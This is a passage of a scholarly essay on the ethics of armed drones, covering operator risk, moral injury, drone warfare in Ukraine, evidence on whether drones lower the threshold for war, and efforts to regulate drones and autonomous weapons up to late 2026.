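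The objection can condemn drones but spare their predecessors only if the two differ in kind. Enemark suggests that the difference is risk to the person using the weapon. A sniper behind enemy lines may have an accident and be unable to get back, a pilot may crash, and anyone in a submerged submarine is in some danger, but a drone operator on another continent faces none of these risks. In his later book, *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), Renic compares snipers and crewed bombers with what he calls "UAV-exclusive violence", in which one side relies on drones alone. On this approach, the difference lies in the campaign rather than the aircraft. A Reaper supporting infantry is part of a war in which both sides lose people, while the strikes in Pakistan were much closer to UAV-exclusive violence.

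Even there, the informants on the ground could die. Kahn could perhaps allow the crew to kill a militiaman who was hunting an informant, as defence of a comrade. But it would be strange if a state could regain its right to kill by putting a few local informants in danger.

Williams (2015), in *Distant intimacy*, locates the difference in the relationship between operator and target. A crew may study someone's life for days or weeks, while the target learns nothing about the crew and can do nothing to affect them. He thinks several differences of degree, each familiar from older weapons, add up to a distinctive relationship that runs in only one direction. He accepts, at least provisionally, an estimate that drones distinguish fighters from civilians better than the plausible alternatives, so his criticism doesn't depend on drones missing their targets. But he needs to explain why it is wrong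 to know much more than one's enemy, given that armies have always relied on spies and scouts.

An old example in just war theory is the poet Robert Graves, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier taking a bath in the First World War. Walzer sympathised with soldiers who held their fire like this, but the rules of war did not require it. Restrepo (2019), in *Naked Soldiers, Naked Terrorists, and the Justifiability of Drone Warfare*, argues that the case for targeted killing follows the same logic as the case for shooting the bather, but that killing an unsuspecting terrorist is worse. One reason is that the attacker may be less sure who the target is. A man bathing behind the enemy's trenches is almost certainly a soldier, but a man in a mountain village may be on a target list because an informant had a grudge. This is a serious objection to many strikes, and it would be equally serious if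 commandos carried them out at great risk to themselves.

### The risk to the operator's conscience

The premise of all these arguments is that the crew is safe. Enemark disputes this because an operator may suffer moral injury, which he treats as a matter of guilt and shame. He distinguishes it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which he traces to fear for one's own life. Sparrow had heard of very high rates of post-traumatic stress among drone crews, but a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators found symptoms in only 4.3%, compared with 10 to 18% among personnel returning from deployment. Another American study, covering 2003 to 2011, found psychological problems at about the same rate as among pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Enemark replies that a low rate of a disorder rooted in fear needn't mean a low rate of guilt.

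He gives three reasons why drone crews might be especially vulnerable:

- Soldiers have traditionally felt that risking their own lives gave them permission to kill, and operators may feel that they lack it.
- Operators may kill at work and be home with their families that evening, so ordinary life keeps reminding them that killing is wrong.
- The camera shows them the target's daily life, and then the body.

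Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force sensor operator, described watching five men carry explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men were asleep and then killed them. He later called this "cowardly murder" and said he suffered from moral injury rather than post-traumatic stress. In an earlier attack, he had watched on an infrared screen as a wounded man bled to death and his body slowly cooled until it was the same colour as the ground.

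Enemark thinks such injuries are more likely after targeted killings than after close air support, in which a crew protects troops in immediate danger and has little time to get to know the enemy. He presents this as a risk to take seriously but doesn't try to measure it. Secrecy has kept most operators from speaking publicly, and Bryant may not be typical.

Even if the risk is common, it isn't the kind Kahn's argument needs. Bryant's guilt came from his own actions, and his later regret didn't make the sleeping men any more dangerous to him. The guilt also doesn't prove that the killing was wrong. If operators feel guilty because they think a soldier must take risks, that belief could still be mistaken.

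Enemark's point about moral injury has a more practical effect on Strawser's position. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk is about potentially lethal danger, and infantry sent in place of a drone would also have to kill, so they might suffer moral injury as well as wounds. Moral injury would count against using drones only if drone crews suffered so much more of it than infantry that the harm outweighed the lives saved. Otherwise, it is a reason to look after operators and perhaps to assign them fewer targeted killings.

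### Ukraine: operators under fire

Williams noted in 2015 that American crews' advantage also depended on fighting enemies who could not easily shoot down their drones. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies had air defences and electronic jammers, and both came to depend on small drones cheap enough to lose. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than two million drones in 2024.

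Many of these were first-person-view drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones, but found that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets. The crews usually worked within several kilometres of the front, often from cellars or dugouts. Each side searched for the other's crews by tracing radio signals or following supply vehicles, and attacked those it found with artillery, bombs or more drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone formation set up in 2024, made hunting Ukrainian operators one of its main tasks.

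These crews clearly meet Kahn's condition. An operator who kills an enemy operator may be killing someone who was looking for him that morning. Galliott's argument doesn't apply to a war between two large armies, and nobody could call the work a desk job that takes no courage. Enemark's reasons change too. The pilot still sees the victim's face, sometimes from a metre or two away, but he has taken a risk and doesn't drive home to the suburbs after each shift. He may well be more likely to develop post-traumatic stress than the crews in Nevada.

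Danger to the crews does much less for the people they attack. A wounded soldier lying in a field can't threaten the pilot whose drone is circling above him, even if artillery may hit the pilot an hour later. Kaempf's idea of a rough symmetry over the whole war would allow the killing, but someone who shares Graves's reluctance will feel the same discomfort as before. The law forbids attacking the soldier anyway if his wounds have clearly put him out of the fight. Civilians gain nothing from the symmetry. Russian drone crews were exposed to Ukrainian fire, but that did not excuse killing civilians. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that the crews had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson since the previous July, killing almost 150, and that these killings were crimes against humanity.

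Both sides in the war have also used drones to attack from a distance. On one night in September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian attack drones and decoys. Most long-range drones of this type follow a programmed route, and the people who launch them are far from the front. Ukraine has sent its own long-range drones deep into Russia. These attacks come closer to the old asymmetry, but each side can strike back, so neither has the general immunity that the United States had over Pakistan.

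The case is also a problem for Kahn. If Ukraine could hold the entire front with drones flown from a safe bunker in Lviv and bring every infantryman home, then on a strict reading of his argument its soldiers would lose the right to kill the invaders as combatants. They would have only the powers of police, because they would no longer be in danger themselves. Kahn could avoid this conclusion by letting them act in defence of Ukrainian civilians. But their permission to kill would then come from the threat to those civilians, as McMahan and Strawser would expect, and would not require the operators to be at risk.

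## Easier wars and new rules: the evidence since 2011

Even if drone crews may rightly kill from a safe bunker, their safety may make it too easy for a state to decide to fight. Johansson thought this safety might affect domestic opinion and so "lower the threshold of entering and sustaining a war". In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), the political scientists Walsh and Schulzke quote this passage among several similar predictions by critics of drones. They found the idea plausible but saw no strong evidence for it, so they tested it on American voters.

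The threshold argument consists of three claims: that drones lower the political cost of using force, that leaders therefore use force more often, and that this is bad. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third. Voters may prefer a drone strike to a raid, yet leaders may order no more attacks than they otherwise would. Leaders who do attack more often may sometimes be right to do so.

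### Public support for attacks

In one experiment, Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being secretary of defense and to choose between two planned attacks. Each person made five such choices. The plans varied at random in six respects, including the weapon, the aim, the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. People were less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than one by drones. The difference between drones and crewed aircraft was small and not statistically significant. Whether an attack used troops or drones mattered about as much as whether it aimed to restrain an aggressive foreign state or to fight terrorism. A high risk to civilians and a good chance of success each mattered more.

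In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke gave people a mock news story about al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. In some versions the United States planned to attack the camps with drones, in others with crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The drone version added that no American personnel would be at risk. The participants were a second representative sample of 1,000 and 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Support was high for every kind of attack, and the differences were again modest.

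So Johansson was probably right about the direction of the effect on opinion, but the effect looks fairly small. The result for crewed aircraft also suggests that drones add little to the effect air power already had. Voters may regard any air strike as safe for their own side when the enemy has few anti-aircraft weapons. But in a June 2014 poll, 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes against Islamic State, while only 43% favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. Perhaps people pay less attention to the pilot's safety when they also have to weigh the chance of success and the danger to civilians.

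Walsh later found reason to doubt even the modest effect. People who read that a government has chosen drones may infer, for example, that the area is especially dangerous for troops, and this could change their answers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three experiments in which the weather determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support for the attack no longer differed between the two. This is a problem for the threshold argument, because the drones in these stories still kept soldiers out of danger, which should have raised support if the soldiers' safety was what people cared about. But if only the weather prevented a ground attack, readers may have assumed that commanders thought one was safe enough to order.

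The doctoral dissertation *Prone to Drone* supports the original prediction. In experiments that varied the amount and type of risk, people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported military action more as a result. The two findings may be compatible if people respond to danger only when a story draws their attention to it.

Civilian deaths may matter more to public support than American military casualties. Lawfare describes an earlier experiment by Walsh that compared a raid with about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, and another that would kill civilians. Of these three drawbacks, the civilian deaths seemed to reduce support the most. A government might therefore gain more support by promising accuracy than by keeping its crews safe. That would also lower the threshold for war, even if the promise was false.

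Most of this research is American. In 2025 Klein and colleagues extended it to Europe with four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, and reported similarities with the United States in all three countries. Like the other surveys, theirs concern how much using force hurts a government politically, and they can't show how often a government will use it.

### Whether leaders attack more often

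There is a theoretical reason to expect that they will. Walsh and Schulzke borrow from a standard account of war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A *a* and B *b*. A can expect *p* − *a* from war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. B will concede up to *p* + *b* to avoid fighting. Both therefore prefer any settlement between these two values to war, a range of width *a* + *b*.

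Let *p* be 0.6, *a* 0.2 and *b* 0.1. A will then accept anything from 0.4 upwards, and B will concede up to 0.7. If drones reduce *a* to 0.05, A will demand at least 0.55, and the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. Each side then has less margin for misjudging the other, but a settlement is still possible, so the model doesn't predict that reducing one side's costs always means more war. If the drones also raise *b*, the range widens again. The model is of little use for understanding the American campaign against al-Qaeda, since neither side was looking for a settlement.

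Pakistan is the obvious place to look for an effect on leaders' behaviour. American drones attacked there from 2004, but never more than four times a year until 2008. Walsh and Schulzke report about 36 strikes in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. The United States had owned armed Predators throughout, so having the weapon doesn't explain the timing. In early 2008 the Bush administration relaxed its rules. Crews no longer had to identify a particular militant leader and could attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, in what became known as signature strikes. The number of strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Walsh and Schulzke connect the fall with stricter procedures introduced from early 2012, though most of it had happened by then.

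Drones may still have made a difference, since it is hard to believe that any president would have sent commandos into Pakistan 122 times in a year. But to measure the effect, we would need to know how many of those attacks the United States would have made without drones, using crewed aircraft or cruise missiles. Comparing states before and after they acquired drones would be similarly difficult, because a state that expects to fight has more reason to buy them.

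In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci (2017) accepts that drones may make war easier but doubts that this is because they save soldiers' lives. He cites a May 2013 speech in which Barack Obama defended drone strikes partly by arguing that sending troops would make Americans look like an occupying army and might cause an international crisis. Di Nucci adds that drone operations are harder for journalists to report on, that local authorities may find them easier to accept, and that they are not subject to some of the procedures and laws that apply to other operations. If these are the real reasons, drones could make war easier even while causing more deaths on the user's own side, for instance by provoking terrorist attacks at home. He offers no evidence that this has happened.

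One of his reasons may be more closely tied to casualties than he suggests. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days, with a possible extension of 30, unless Congress authorises them. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the limit didn't apply to its operations in Libya, partly because American forces faced little danger there and had no troops on the ground. The United States made 145 drone strikes in Libya that year. Crewed aircraft also took part, so one can't attribute the legal argument to drones alone. Still, the safety of the attacker's forces helped a government avoid a vote on the use of force, and Johansson's argument can explain this without assuming any change in public opinion.

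Drones may also make some conflicts less likely to grow. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, who hid from them for six days as the media followed the story. When the United States lost a Predator over Bosnia later that summer, few people paid much attention. A government that loses only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked 259 Americans about sending aircraft into a potentially hostile area, shooting down an adversary's aircraft, and escalating after the loss of one's own. Its *Proliferated Drones* reports clear and statistically significant differences between attitudes to drones and to crewed aircraft. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the questions are useful because they separate the decision to take a risk from the decision to respond when it goes wrong. Brunstetter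 and Braun suggested in 2011 that drones would make small wars easier to start while helping to prevent larger ones. If they are right, a simple count of wars would be a poor test of the threshold argument.

### Whether a lower threshold is bad

Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu replied to the threshold argument in their chapter of *Killing by Remote Control* (2013). They argued that even if drones make war more likely, this could be a good thing, because fear of casualties also prevents justified wars. In 1994 the Clinton administration stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide, a few months after 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu. NATO did intervene in Kosovo, but its concern for its own forces made it less able to prevent atrocities and increased the danger to civilians. In their view, drones could make such interventions both more likely and more effective.

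Di Nucci thinks they make a good case that a lower threshold isn't always bad, but he thinks the more important question is whether the additional justified interventions outweigh all the other uses of force that drones make possible. He also warns against answering it by counting just and unjust wars. A humanitarian intervention would probably still look like a war, but a targeted killing might not count as one, so the comparison could leave out much of the unjust violence.

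Walsh and Schulzke's results give some reason for pessimism about the balance. People preferred drones to ground troops whether the aim was to fight terrorism or to protect foreigners, but humanitarian interventions received the least support of the four aims they compared. Drones would then make every kind of intervention politically easier, and the public would remain keener on counterterrorism. This ranking isn't fixed, however, since stopping genocide did about as well as fighting terrorism in the experiment with paired attack plans. The example of Rwanda also raises a practical problem, because neighbours and militiamen did much of the killing with machetes, in thousands of places at once. Drones might have destroyed the radio station that incited them, but troops on the ground would still have had to protect people.

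Other results count against the fear that riskless war makes voters reckless. Walsh and Schulzke tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. People presented with a risky military venture and a non-violent alternative wanted to try the alternative first, even when drones were available. This fits just war theory's condition of last resort. In another experiment, people read about an accurate air attack that unexpectedly killed civilians. They proposed compensating the victims' families with about $30,000 when the aircraft was a drone and about $27,000 when it had a crew, although they had expected similar harm to civilians in both cases. They may have had more sympathy for the victims of the drone attack because there was no pilot to worry about. But generosity after an attack is a poor substitute for refusing to support it, and survey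 respondents don't bear the consequences of their answers.

The moral claim therefore depends heavily on which wars the fear of casualties was preventing. Beauchamp and Savulescu are right to welcome drones if that fear mostly stopped governments from rescuing people. But if it mostly prevented wars of choice, Johansson's worry is justified even if the effect on public opinion is small, because a modest shift can change a close decision.

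### Whether drones need their own rules

A strong legal objection to Johansson's call for revised or additional rules is that the general rules on attacks already cover every weapon. A drone is only an aircraft that carries weapons, and a missile does the same damage whether a Reaper or a helicopter fires it. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only in extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to someone's life, which already rules out almost any planned missile strike. On this view, governments that misuse drones are breaking or stretching existing law, and could do the same with a new treaty.

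Signature strikes show the strength and limits of this objection. In the border region of Pakistan where most of the strikes took place, many men with no connection to the insurgents carried guns and travelled in groups. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A crew that attacks unidentified people because they look like militants seems to violate this rule, so the practice can't be explained by a gap in the law. (The United States has never ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.) But the protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, or how long a crew must watch before firing when its drone can circle for hours. A rule written for drones could settle these questions, and Johansson had something close to this in mind when she complained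 that the laws were too wide.

The most detailed proposal that Walsh and Schulzke discuss comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, who want states that use drones to join an international accountability regime. Each state would set up a supervisory agency, and the members would monitor one another. They would discuss and agree on strikes in advance, with a procedure for approving urgent ones afterwards, and would have to explain their reasons and publish the results. This addresses the threshold directly, since each state would have to justify its attacks to people outside its government. Boyle proposes a more modest United Nations body that would investigate the use and sale of drones and could draw attention to abuses, but couldn't forbid a strike.

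States seem unlikely to accept the stronger version. Few governments would show a target list to their rivals, and Walsh and Schulzke doubt that American voters would want to give up the freedom to use drones unilaterally, since their respondents had little confidence in international organisations other than NATO. Supporters of regulation argued that the United States should act while it still led the field and could shape the rules. Sparrow had expected it to accept limits only once competitors could threaten it in the same way. If both were right, the United States would accept limits only after losing some of its influence over the rules.

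### What states have agreed

In October 2016 the United States and more than 40 other governments issued a declaration on the export and use of armed drones. They affirmed that international law applies to these weapons, called for responsible exports that take account of the buyer's record, encouraged transparency about sales, and promised to keep discussing the subject. The declaration is political and creates no legal duties. It doesn't define responsible use, and two of the main exporters, China and Israel, did not join it.

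Governments have also set rules for themselves. In 2013 the Obama administration required near certainty that a strike outside areas of active hostilities would not kill or injure civilians. The rule was stricter than proportionality in attack and applied to crewed aircraft as well as drones. It was easy to undo, and Donald Trump's administration replaced it with looser rules in 2017.

The main negotiations since then have concerned autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules on weapons that kill without human control. On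 the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia were likely to resist. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night of talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had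 been removed. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The nations at the UN talks gave themselves until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for more. Russia and the United States can still veto any binding rule the talks produce.

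Even a successful treaty would not have met Johansson's call, because a Reaper whose crew chooses the target is not an autonomous weapon. None of the convention's five existing protocols deals with drones. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, governs its parties' transfers of combat aircraft, which many of them take to include armed drones, but it does not govern the decision to attack. As of early December 2026, no binding international rule deals specifically with the use of remotely piloted armed drones. A ban on autonomous weapons might even increase the use of remotely piloted ones, since an army that had to keep a person in control could still keep that person far from the fighting.
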